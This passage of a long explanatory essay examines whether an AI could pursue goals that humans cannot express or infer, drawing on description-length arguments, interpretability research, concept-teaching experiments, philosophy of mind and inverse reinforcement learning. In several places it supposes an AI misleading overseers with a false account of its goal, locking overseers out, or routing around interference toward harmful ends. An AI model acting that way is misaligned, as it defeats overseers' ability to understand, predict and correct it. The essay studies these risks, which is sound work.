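The same calculation applies when an AI interprets human goals. Making one's friends laugh might take 20 bits to state in A and 220 in B, if B has no short way to refer to humour. An AI that applied the simplicity prior in B would give this goal a weight of 2⁻²²⁰, and might favour an explanation that is shorter in B, such as that people laugh to exercise their lungs. The constant for translating human goals into B can differ from the constant for the other direction, because it is the length of a different translator, written in B. An AI that has learned from a great deal of human writing may already have most of that translator.

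The theorem limits how many bits the choice of language can add to a description, but that limit, c, may be much larger than the description of a goal that seems simple to its owner. The addition matters little when the description is long. An extra 200 bits, for example, adds only 0.02 per cent to a file of a million bits. But if the translator took a million bits, or about 40 pages of print, the theorem would guarantee only that a 20-bit goal in B takes no more than 1,000,020 bits in A. With a bound that loose, people might find the goal easy to state or might never manage to read it.

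Lacking a word for something often makes it only slightly harder to express. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, where English has only "blue". English speakers can express the difference by adding "light" or "dark".

Overseers could always describe an AI's goal by copying out the whole network and saying that the goal is whatever this network steers towards. For a network of ten billion weights stored at 16 bits each, the copy would take 160 billion bits. This description would be complete, but nobody could use it to judge whether they approved of the goal. Any finite machine's goal can be described this way, so the definition of an inexpressible goal has to include the word "usable".

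There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description of something, so overseers with only a long, clumsy account of a goal usually couldn't tell whether a short one exists.

### Xeno-representations

The description-length argument leaves open whether real networks use distinctions that are costly for humans to express. Pierucci and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that researchers should look for them in large language models. They use M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, H for those that people can adequately relate to human concepts, and X for the rest. X contains the xeno-representations, and

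M = H ∪ X

which means that every distinction in M belongs either to H or to X. The equation only sorts the possibilities, and X could turn out to be empty.

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it reliably in the network and produce consistent effects by changing it. They have interpreted it when they can also say what it represents. For example, Arditi and colleagues (2024) did both for refusal. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that made the model refuse far fewer requests when removed and more when added. Researchers could identify a xeno-representation but not interpret it.

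Most of the representations that researchers report finding inside models are of familiar concepts, such as sentiment, location or truthfulness. Pierucci and colleagues attribute this partly to the methods. Researchers often choose a human concept, collect examples with and without it, and look for a matching pattern in the network. Even when a method doesn't start from a chosen concept, researchers tend to judge it by whether people can label the results. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found aliens in such a large universe. I agree that a search for familiar concepts could easily miss unfamiliar ones, but this isn't evidence that models contain any.

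They use a counting argument to show how many unfamiliar distinctions are possible. A property of a network's internal states is any way of dividing those states into the ones that have it and the ones that don't. If the network could be in infinitely many states, it would have more properties than there are finite descriptions. All the finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the subsets of an infinite set can't be.

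A real network runs on a computer with limited precision, so it has only finitely many states. For example, ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states. A property is either true or false of each state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of ones and zeros under 1,000 bits long, and each can describe at most one property. The share of properties with a description that short is therefore less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ divided by 2¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 2²⁴, which is less than one in 16 million.

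One can describe any property of the ten units in about 1,024 bits by listing whether each state has it. That is about 125 characters of ordinary text, or one longish sentence. For nearly all properties, no description is much shorter than this list. A large language model has too many possible states for anyone to write out such a list.

None of this shows that a trained model uses any property that people can't describe. Nearly all the properties in the count are arbitrary, like a list of towns drawn from a hat, and Pierucci and colleagues do not treat them as representations. The same counting argument also applies to the network. If the part that reads the ten units has weights totalling 500 bits, those weights can be set in at most 2⁵⁰⁰ ways. For a single yes-or-no answer, that part can therefore pick out at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, so it can't use most of the ones that people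 can't describe.

Any property a network uses has a description about as long as the part of the network that computes it. In a model with billions of weights, that description could be far too long for a person to follow. Only an experiment could show whether nearly all the properties that training produces also have short descriptions in human terms.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest using such an experiment to look for an internal structure with three properties. Researchers should be able to find it repeatedly across a defined range of situations, and changing it should measurably affect the model's computation or behaviour. Attempts to interpret it should give weak or conflicting results even though the structure stays stable. As safeguards, they recommend comparing the effects of changing the structure with those of random changes of the same size, and testing it on data that wasn't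 used to find it.

The third property is the hardest to establish. Researchers may fail to interpret a structure because it has no human meaning, because their tools are poor, or because nobody has yet had the right idea. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. A single good interpretation could therefore disqualify a candidate. Researchers also have not agreed how much failed effort is enough to call a structure a xeno-representation.

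The paper reports no experiments of its own, and its examples are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that goes somewhere unexpected, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "A broken expectation" nearly covers these cases, but the model might group them by something more exact. Another example, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a letter or another spelling feature. The paper grants that people could describe the echoid completely once they had found it, so it shouldn't count as a xeno-representation by the paper's own definition.

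Even a confirmed xeno-representation need not be a goal, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar representation can influence an agent's actions without being one. A model might use a strange distinction to predict the next word, much as a person riding a bicycle uses muscle patterns she can't describe. The distinction would make a goal inexpressible only if the model steered towards outcomes defined by it.

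### Which concepts are likely to be shared

The Chicago essay predicts that some of an AI's concepts will diverge from human ones much more than others. An AI that has learned to recognise dogs and tables will probably keep using features like ours, because there may be no better way to tell what people count as a dog. Weak image-recognition systems often rely on confused features, and stronger ones on more human-like features. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to diverge. People have replaced theirs several times since the ancient Greeks, while their idea of a dog has hardly changed, and an AI much better at science would probably invent more.

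According to the essay, human and AI concepts will probably also differ when they are invented for a particular activity. Without chess, nobody would think of treating a piece of wood as a pawn. An AI with its own activities might invent many such concepts, and people who didn't take part in those activities would have no reason to form them.

A capable AI still has some reason to keep simple concepts where they work well enough, because they can save computation. Working out a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics, for example, would take far more computation than the classical method. But a powerful new concept can make many problems easier once someone has done the work of finding it.

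On this view, most goals about visible objects, such as titanium cubes, would probably be easy to express, but a goal that refers to a quantity in an AI's new physics might not be. The essay supports its sorting of concepts with argument and everyday examples but does not test it on trained models.

Learning mostly from human writing strongly pushes language models toward human concepts, but further training can weaken this influence. Pierucci and colleagues describe a study by Kottur and colleagues (2017) in which agents developed codes that people found hard to interpret but that let the agents do a shared task almost perfectly. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) started with agents that communicated in human language, then rewarded them only for success at a non-linguistic task. The agents' messages remained useful to them but drifted away from ordinary usage. These results are better evidence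 that agents can develop strange languages than that they can develop strange concepts, because an unreadable code may still express ordinary meanings.

If different minds tend to arrive at the same picture of the world, humans have less to fear from unfamiliar concepts. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis holds that some features of the world lead almost any learner to similar concepts. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for neural networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they tend towards a shared statistical picture of reality, even when they train on different tasks and different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

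Researchers test whether two models represent things alike by comparing how they arrange the same items. For example, if one model places dogs near wolves and far from lorries, researchers can check whether the other does too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that the usual measures of similarity need correcting for the size of the models. After this correction, they found much weaker evidence that the models' overall arrangements converge, but the same items were still close neighbours across models. They call this more modest claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

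The two positions are like a disagreement about maps. Two maps can show the same villages next to each other and still lay out the country differently. Agreement between models about which concepts are close together suggests that they share many everyday distinctions, but it gives less assurance about goals that depend on how a model organises large and distant areas of knowledge.

Both studies compare models with one another, so even complete agreement would not show whether humans represent things the same way. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that people lack. They also mention a more encouraging hypothesis, that features shared by independently trained networks are more likely to match activity in human brains than features peculiar to one network.

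### New words and new chess ideas

If a model has an unfamiliar concept, people might be able to learn it and name it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that humans and machines have different concepts, and that we should develop new words to teach human concepts to machines and machine concepts to humans. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

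*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for adding such words to Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers added an invented word, put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and supplied answers of the kind they wanted. Training changed only the numbers for the new word.

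The researchers tried seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattering answers and wrong answers. On 100 new questions, the invented words closed on average 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, and checked each definition by putting it into the request in place of the word and measuring whether Gemma still behaved the same way. Longer definitions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39 per cent.

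Gemma's worst definition was of an invented word that made the model use "like" much more often than usual. The word worked fully, but Gemma's description of it closed only 32 per cent of the gap. Anyone who read a few of the answers could have explained the word better. A model's failure to explain one of its concepts is therefore poor evidence that humans cannot express the concept.

Another of the invented words stood for one-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms, Gemma included "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never encountered the invented word. Hewitt and Tafjord's team call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It is a small example of two models converging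 on a use of a word that people don't share. But people can easily describe what "lack" does once someone has measured its effect.

Nearly all the concepts in these experiments come from people. The clearest exception is an invented word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable. Anyone with access to that model can test whether an answer qualifies, but saying what the qualifying answers have in common is much harder. *Concept Tokens* (2026) also teaches a machine something people can already describe. It trains a new word on written descriptions instead, such as the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower with the name replaced throughout, and texts about an invented tower in Montevideo.

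New words can also make models perform worse. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that replacing one word in a text with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation performance on average.

An experiment with chess players comes closer to teaching people a machine's concept. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that might represent chess concepts unknown to people. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the search as very difficult.

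Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if another network could learn it from positions that illustrated it. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then gave four grandmasters puzzles based on concepts that passed. The players first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's play in positions illustrating the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles.

All four players' scores rose in the last round, from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44. These percentages are consistent with three players having 12 puzzles in a round and the fourth having 16, which would mean the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. With so few players and puzzles, some of the improvement could be due to chance or practice.

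The results still suggest that people can pick up at least part of a machine's concept from examples. They don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because Schut and colleagues chose the teachable ones. A candidate could be rejected because it was noise or had little influence on play, so the rejected 97.6 per cent were not necessarily beyond human understanding. A grandmaster might also learn to find AlphaZero's move without being able to say what the positions have in common.

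The players had other advantages that an AI's overseers might lack. They had spent their lives playing the same game as AlphaZero, and the researchers could check the answer to every puzzle. The players also knew AlphaZero's goal from the start, so however strange its moves looked, they could ask how each one helped it to win.

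## Whether an incomprehensible goal could be explained, or would count as a goal

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play already knew that it was trying to win. An AI with an inexpressible goal would have to explain the goal itself, and some people doubt that it could, even if it were patient and honest. Some philosophers also question whether something that nobody could make sense of would be a goal at all.

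### From amoebas to humans

The comparison between people and chimpanzees comes from readers' comments on a LessWrong post of April 2014. The commenter who proposed it said that an amoeba can never comprehend a fish, a fish can never comprehend a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee can never comprehend human ethics, and saw no reason why this pattern should stop with humans. If it continues, even the most benevolent AI would be unable to explain its goals to the cleverest human, and might not use any idea as familiar as "goal" or "explain".

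The lower steps don't support this very well. An amoeba can't comprehend fish because it has no brain and can't comprehend anything. The step from chimpanzees to humans is the only one involving an animal that people have seriously tried to explain things to.

It is also unclear what separates chimpanzees from humans. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, thinks it unlikely that our ancestors acquired fundamentally new mental algorithms after the two lineages split, because the brains are so similar and there was little time. If he is right, a huge gap in comprehension can arise without a new kind of brain. This supports the ladder argument, since a similar gap could arise between us and an AI. But it is also consistent with the idea that chimpanzees mainly lack language, which we would share with an AI.

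The commenter expected an AI's goals to be more complex than ours, because goals seem to get more complex from protozoa to primates. Another reader answered that natural selection usually adds new goals to old ones, but someone building an AI doesn't have to. That answer is weaker for a neural network, since nobody designs the goals that gradient descent produces.

A more useful reply is that even if an AI had concepts no human could follow, its final goal might not refer to any of them. The paperclip maximiser could have a physics that nobody else understands and still have the simple goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

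### Could a patient AI explain itself?

If the goal does depend on one of these concepts, the most obvious reply to the ladder argument is that people have a general-purpose language and chimpanzees do not. One reader thought that an AI and its listeners would eventually understand each other if they had unlimited time to talk. The AI could use as many sentences, stories and encyclopaedias as it liked in place of a single equivalent word.

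The ladder's defender was unconvinced and described a musician friend who knew most of the words at the defender's PhD defence but found most of the talk meaningless. Other readers pointed out that she could have learned the mathematics behind the words. The defender accepted that years of work could close some of the gap but thought a wide enough gap would never close completely. The musician's experience is weak evidence for this, because she and the physicists had the same kind of brain and differed in education.

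The reader who relied on language then tried to prove that no AI could arrive at an untranslatable idea. An AI, the reader argued, would learn its first language from us. If it could explain a new word in that language, people could in principle learn the word too. If it couldn't, it could never have explained the word to itself, and would have no way to tell the word from nonsense.

As a different reader pointed out, this proof overlooks another way of learning words. People often notice a pattern in the world and then name it, without defining the name in older words. An AI might do the same with a pattern that we can't perceive. The reader imagined explaining one such word with a list of 10²⁰ recordings, each 1,000 hours long and labelled with how much it had of the property the word named. The list would be a complete explanation in a human format, but no human could use it, because playing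 all the recordings would take about 800 million times the present age of the universe.

Another reply to the ladder argument is that cleverer minds are also better at explaining. A fish can't tell an amoeba anything, but people can teach chimpanzees to help with simple tasks and show a dog what they dislike. If this trend continues, a superintelligence might be a far better teacher than any human. The reader who made this point admitted to having no idea whether the explainer's skill would grow faster than the difficulty of the ideas.

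The ladder's defender replied that a dog learns only a small and simple part of what its owner wants. An AI might similarly give us a simplified version of its ethics, like a set of commandments, and we would admire it as a great achievement of philosophy without realising how much it left out. A brilliant teacher can find a short explanation that everyone else has missed, but only if one exists.

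Some ideas may also be too large for a human mind to hold. One reader imagined a concept that takes 100,000 pages to write down, where no page makes sense unless you have most of the others in mind, and no shorter version is useful. At two minutes a page, a person could read it all in about 20 months of full-time work, but would not understand it, because human working memory holds only a few things at once.

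People can work around this limit. A reader with some training in physics observed that nobody can recite *Moby-Dick* from memory, yet many people have understood it. Someone given an operating system printed in ones and zeros could convert it into a programming language and study it one part at a time. The disagreement is therefore about whether every important idea can be divided into parts that make sense separately. Operating systems can, partly because human programmers wrote them that way. Nobody had an example of a goal that can't, and it is hard to see how anyone could give one.

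As another commenter noted, an immortal person with a planet's worth of paper could calculate by hand everything the AI would do. But that person might still have no idea what the AI was trying to achieve.

### Predicting a goal and grasping it

One participant proposed a test of whether an explanation has worked. Suppose an AI tries to explain its goals to someone, then gives her thousand-word descriptions of several possible future worlds and asks her to rank them in the AI's order of preference. The explanation succeeds to the extent that she ranks them more accurately than she would have without it. The participant expected to do better at this test after an explanation, but did not expect a chimpanzee to manage anything similar.

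The test measures how much someone understands. Ten worlds make 45 pairs, and someone who guesses will put about half of them in the right order. Someone who gets 36 right after the explanation has learned a good deal about the AI's goal, though not all of it. The AI's choice of words doesn't matter. The participant was happy to call the thing being explained "fleem", as long as the explanation improved the ranking.

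The ladder's defender doubted that an AI could write the descriptions, since the important differences between the worlds might be impossible to express in human language. This is a fair objection to the test as stated, but using pictures or real choices instead would avoid some of the difficulty. A chimpanzee or a dog might then do better than the participant expected. A dog that sees its owner pick up the lead can predict a walk, so by this standard it understands a little about what its owner wants.

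Most of the disagreement comes from using two different standards of understanding. The test measures **prediction**, the ability to foresee what an agent will choose. The ladder's defender was asking for **grasp**, the ability to think with the agent's concepts and follow its reasons. The musician might have learned to tell from the examiners' faces which answers pleased them, and so predicted the result of the defence without grasping any of the physics. We can also grasp a goal without sharing it, as we grasp what the Pebblesorters are doing without wanting correct heaps ourselves.

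People might well be able to predict an AI's preferences without understanding its goal. After seeing thousands of the AI's rankings, they could learn to predict new ones by intuition, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's moves, and still be unable to say what the preferred worlds had in common.

Predictions of this kind are less reliable when circumstances change. Someone who has only memorised the correct heaps up to 100 can't judge a heap of 103, while someone who understands that the Pebblesorters want prime numbers can judge a heap of any size. The test should therefore include worlds unlike those in the explanation. It should also compare her rankings with what the AI does when it has a choice, because an AI that wanted to mislead her could give a false account of its goal and then mark her answers to match.

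Overseers might not need to understand the whole goal. The ladder's defender compared a benevolent AI to a person who leaves a lake unpolluted for the fish. The fish might think the person shares their goals, though human goals are vastly more complicated. Another reader replied that the person does share the fish's goals about the lake, and has other goals that don't conflict with them. An AI could have a goal that we mostly can't understand and still treat us quite predictably. But the fish can't check whether the person would still keep the lake clean after finding another use for it.

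### What Yampolskiy's impossibility claims cover

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a more formal case that we could not understand a superintelligence. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. He defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a 100 per cent accurate explanation of certain decisions.

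His main example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless to most people. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is easy to follow but leaves out 98 others that contributed.

Yampolskiy then compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing any information. No method can shorten every file, by the same counting argument that shows most unfamiliar properties have no short description. He concludes that some decisions will have no explanation that is both shorter than the model and complete. An AI could make only decisions that have short explanations, but these would not always be the best decisions.

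This conclusion depends on how much an explanation has to preserve. Suppose the network approves anyone who scores at least 30 points. An applicant's two most important facts give her 40 points, and the other 98 can lower her score by at most 6 in total. The two facts fully explain her approval, since she would have passed whatever the other 98 were. They don't explain her exact score, but an explanation of the approval doesn't have to. The counting argument proves that some files can't be compressed, but it doesn't show that the decisions people care about are among them.

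Another argument relies on differences in intelligence. Adults tell small children that a stork brings babies because the children couldn't follow the biology, and Yampolskiy expects an even larger gap between a superintelligence and us. He predicts that people won't be able to understand ideas that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But an IQ score compares one person's performance with other people's, and there is no established way to score an idea on that scale. He also points out that people hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. This repeats the working-memory argument, and the same replies apply.

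He also appeals to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. If each decision corresponds to a mathematical statement and each explanation to a proof, some decisions have no explanation. But an AI that acted on an unprovable statement would have no proof either. It could honestly explain that it had guessed, and what led it to that guess.

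*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people call something "impossible" either because someone has proved it impossible from stated axioms or merely because they can't see any way to do it. The results about compression and arithmetic prove impossibility in the first sense, but they don't concern AI's goals or human understanding. Nobody has proved the claim about the intelligence gap, which does concern human understanding.

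Together, the 2019 arguments make it very likely that some decisions of an advanced AI would have no complete explanation that a person could follow. Yampolskiy goes further in his conclusion, saying that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. One of his examples seems to refute this. A chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a good player could check the moves one by one.

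The chess example also shows that the arguments hardly apply to goals. The 12 moves justify the sacrifice only to someone who already knows that the program is trying to checkmate its opponent. That goal is far simpler than many of the decisions the program makes to reach it. A proof that people couldn't follow those decisions wouldn't show whether they could state the goal.

Yampolskiy discusses goals only briefly. He quotes a warning that if we can't understand AIs' thoughts, we won't be able to sort out conflicts between their interests and ours, and he cites a proof about the limits of deducing preferences from behaviour.

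### Davidson on languages that nobody could translate

The ladder argument assumes that an AI could have a goal that we could never make sense of. The philosopher Donald Davidson gives a reason to question this in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973). He argues against the idea that people or cultures might have entirely different systems of concepts. On his account, two people share a system if they can translate each other's languages, so someone with completely alien concepts would have to speak a language of which we could translate no significant part.

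Davidson argues that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. He admits that this is too quick, because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. He supports it by considering what speakers must be like. A woman who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intentionally present herself as believing it. It seems unlikely that we could attribute such detailed beliefs and intentions to her without being able to translate her words.

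Davidson also considers whether small differences between languages could add up to an untranslatable one. We might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and a Saturnian might be able to translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson replies that we would need to know that the Saturnian really was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, but we would then have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

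Similarly, suppose an AI whose speech people understand well reports that it understands its successor's goal but can't put it into human language. Davidson's doubt applies to this report. But the overseers could ask the older AI to predict what its successor will choose in a thousand new situations, without letting it inspect or run the successor. Predictions far better than any human's would be some evidence that the older AI had learned the successor's goal. The overseers could get this evidence without translating an explanation of the goal, so the test partly answers Davidson's question about the Saturnian.

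Davidson's argument is strongest against a total failure of translation, and an AI that has learned from human writing would be far from that. We might understand nearly everything it said except the word for its goal. Davidson thinks partial failures don't clearly reveal different concepts either, because we can interpret people only by assuming they agree with us about most things, and we can attribute any remaining disagreement to their beliefs or to their use of words. If a companion with good eyesight points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he may just use "yawl" differently.

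That is good advice for anyone who thinks they have found an alien concept, but it doesn't guarantee that we could always work out what the strange word means. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* summarises Davidson as concluding that no one could be in a position to judge that others' concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own. But an AI that shared nearly all our concepts and had one inexpressible goal would not be radically different in this way.

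### Dennett on who has to see the pattern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also ties goals to interpretation, but his standard is prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. Someone could take the physical stance and predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts. It is easier to take the design stance and assume that the clock will ring at the set time, as its makers intended. For people, animals and chess computers, the easiest method is often the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever best gets it what it wants.

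Dennett holds that if treating something as a rational agent lets us make many reliable predictions about its behaviour, that is enough for it to really have beliefs and desires. He is willing to include a clam, which on his view keeps its shell shut while it believes danger is near.

The method needs a starting list of desires. For people, Dennett begins with desires such as survival, food, comfort and entertainment. Mentioning one of these usually answers the question "Why?", because nobody needs a further reason for wanting to be comfortable. Bizarre desires need a special explanation. An observer who used the human list for an AI might start with the wrong desires, and if the AI's goal were inexpressible, the observer could never add the right one by revising the list.

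It might seem to follow that the AI has no such desire. In an earlier paper, *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett calls anything that people can predict in this way an intentional system, and adds that the label depends on how a particular observer explains its behaviour. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* sets out the objection that a Martian super-scientist who could predict every human movement from physics would not need to mention beliefs or desires. People would then have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martian, so whether anyone believes anything would be subjective.

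Dennett answers, as quoted in *The intentional stance*, that the Martians would be missing a real pattern, one that exists whether or not they notice it. They can predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they don't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

We might be in the Martians' position with an advanced AI. Engineers can already calculate a network's outputs exactly by running it. They could do this for an AI with an inexpressible goal and never see that many different sequences of outputs were all ways of bringing about the same thing. Dennett's answer implies that the AI's goal would be real if an observer with other concepts could see this and use it to predict the AI, even though the intentional stance would be of little use to us.

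Not every strange description of an AI's behaviour is a goal. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that fits around all the socks he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no scientist has any use for it. Similarly, an alleged goal that merely lists everything an AI has done so far would not help predict what it does next.

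### A saucer of mud and a man who turns on radios

Davidson and Dennett are relevant mainly to goals that nobody can express. Two other philosophers are more relevant to arbitrary goals, where it is hard to see why anyone would want the thing. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says he just wants it, and not for anything.

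If a man says he wants some mud, Anscombe thinks his listeners would look for what seemed desirable to him about it. The mud might be a symbol, or it might delight him, or he might want to own something. Any of these answers would do, because people find many different things good. But if he rejects them all and insists that he merely wants the mud, she thinks his words no longer make sense, because wanting something, for a creature that can say why it wants it, involves seeing some good in it.

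In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagines a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he isn't afraid of silence. He sees nothing good about the radios being on. Quinn argues that this state gives the man no reason at all to turn on a radio. He is arguing against the theory that a desire is just a disposition to bring something about, and that such dispositions make our actions reasonable.

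The cube maximizer closely resembles Quinn's man. If Quinn is right, we can understand how it works and still be right that it has no reason to make cubes. The same argument weakens the claim that human goals are just as arbitrary as cubes, since people can usually say what they find good about friendship or a joke. A defender of that claim would answer that "it was funny" satisfies only other creatures with a sense of humour, and that the cube maximizer might say "it was a cube" with as much confidence. Anscombe's test doesn't settle who gets to judge the answer.

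An inexpressible goal is a harder case for both of them. Anscombe's listeners know what mud is but can't find anything good in it. If an AI told its overseers that it wanted something because of a quality they had no concept of, they couldn't tell whether that quality was a good reason to want it, so they shouldn't conclude that the AI was or wasn't like the man with the radios.

### Steering towards an end nobody can characterise

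Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant with forty tanks. Its supplies differ each month, but it always fills the tanks with a similar set of mixtures. No chemist can say what the mixtures have in common, though a computer program trained on past results can tell them apart from other mixtures almost every time. If someone drains a tank, the AI refills it by a different method.

Many starting points lead to the same narrow range of results, and the AI compensates for interference, which is good evidence that it is steering. The overseers can also predict that next month's mixtures will pass the program's test. None of this depends on whether the mixtures are worth having.

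Anscombe would ask what is desirable about the mixtures, and nobody could tell her. Quinn would deny that a mere disposition to produce them gives the AI a reason to do so. Someone persuaded by them might refuse to call the mixtures a goal and instead call them, say, an outcome the plant tends towards. This is a reasonable way to use the word "goal", but the AI will produce the mixtures whatever they are called. An end is **rationally intelligible** if an observer can see why an agent would pursue it, which is a separate question from whether an agent **reliably steers** towards it.

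How dangerous an AI is depends on what it steers toward, whether or not that counts as a goal. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell is concerned about machines that are good at choosing actions whose expected results score highly on their utility function. This becomes a problem if the function doesn't match human values, even if the machine isn't conscious and the function makes no sense to anyone. A flood can be dangerous without having a goal, but it doesn't look for another way round when people build a wall, as the AI at the chemical plant would. If that AI's mixtures were poisonous, they would be just as dangerous if its overseers decided that it didn't really want to make them.

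It would still help the overseers to know what the mixtures were for, or at least what they had in common. The trained program recognises the results in this plant, but if the AI took over a shipping company or a different kind of factory, nobody could say what would count as the same result there. The overseers would lose the ability to predict the AI just as it gained new powers. They also would not know which materials to keep from the AI or what they could offer it instead, whereas people who know about the man with the radios can keep radios away from him.

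## Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

Many different goals can lead to the same actions, so the overseers of the chemical plant may not be able to work out what its AI is after, however long they watch it. *Aligned with Whom?* says that in principle we can translate back and forth between an agent's goals and its actions. To show why it helps to think in terms of goals, it gives the example of a driver who sees someone walk straight up to a crossing and assumes that the person wants to cross the road. But the driver guesses correctly because she already knows what people at crossings usually want.

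### Working backwards to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes. Training then searches for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and searches for a reward function under which that policy would be the best one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using it to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

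Ng and Russell found that many reward functions can fit the same policy. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes every policy optimal because none can earn more than another. They therefore suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the others by as much as possible. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the behaviour itself doesn't show that the rule is right.

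Another kind of ambiguity is harder to spot. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a certain change to the reward never affects which policies are best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the formula:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must assign zero to states where the task has ended. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

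The additions cancel out. When the agent arrives in a state, it gains that state's Φ, discounted by one step. When it leaves, it loses the same Φ one step later, and the delay discounts the loss by the same amount. Only the starting state's Φ remains:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change its starting state, so the additions give it no reason to act differently.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a delivery robot cares only about parcels. We set Φ at 100 for a certain bridge and 0 everywhere else. The robot gains 90 when it steps onto the bridge and loses 100 when it steps off. If it steps off straight away, the loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 90. If it stays on the bridge forever, it loses 10 at every step, which also adds up to 90 after discounting. Either way, the loss cancels the gain, so the robot chooses the same routes as before, even though someone who read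 the list of rewards might think it valued arriving at the bridge.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the behaviour leads to the same result in the intended use. Someone who only wants to predict a perfectly rational robot can ignore ambiguity of this kind. Other ambiguities matter when the agent's options change. For example, an agent that can press a button to release a red or a blue token with equal probability may value each token at 5, or red at 10 and blue at 0. It presses the button equally often either way, because the average value is the same. If it could choose the colour, it would have no preference in the first case and would choose red in the second.

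Behaviour also puts no limit on the reward for a step impossible in the agent's present surroundings. If an AI has never been able to lock its overseers out, its record doesn't show how much it would value doing so. It might reveal this only after gaining the ability.

Overseers can reduce this ambiguity by testing an agent in many environments, if they can assume that the agent always makes the best choice for its goal.

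### Tea, coffee and unreliable choices

People often fail to choose what is best for their own goals. Researchers commonly allow for this by assuming that an agent is noisily rational, which means that it makes mistakes but makes fewer of them when more is at stake. For a woman who chooses between tea and coffee each morning, the formula is

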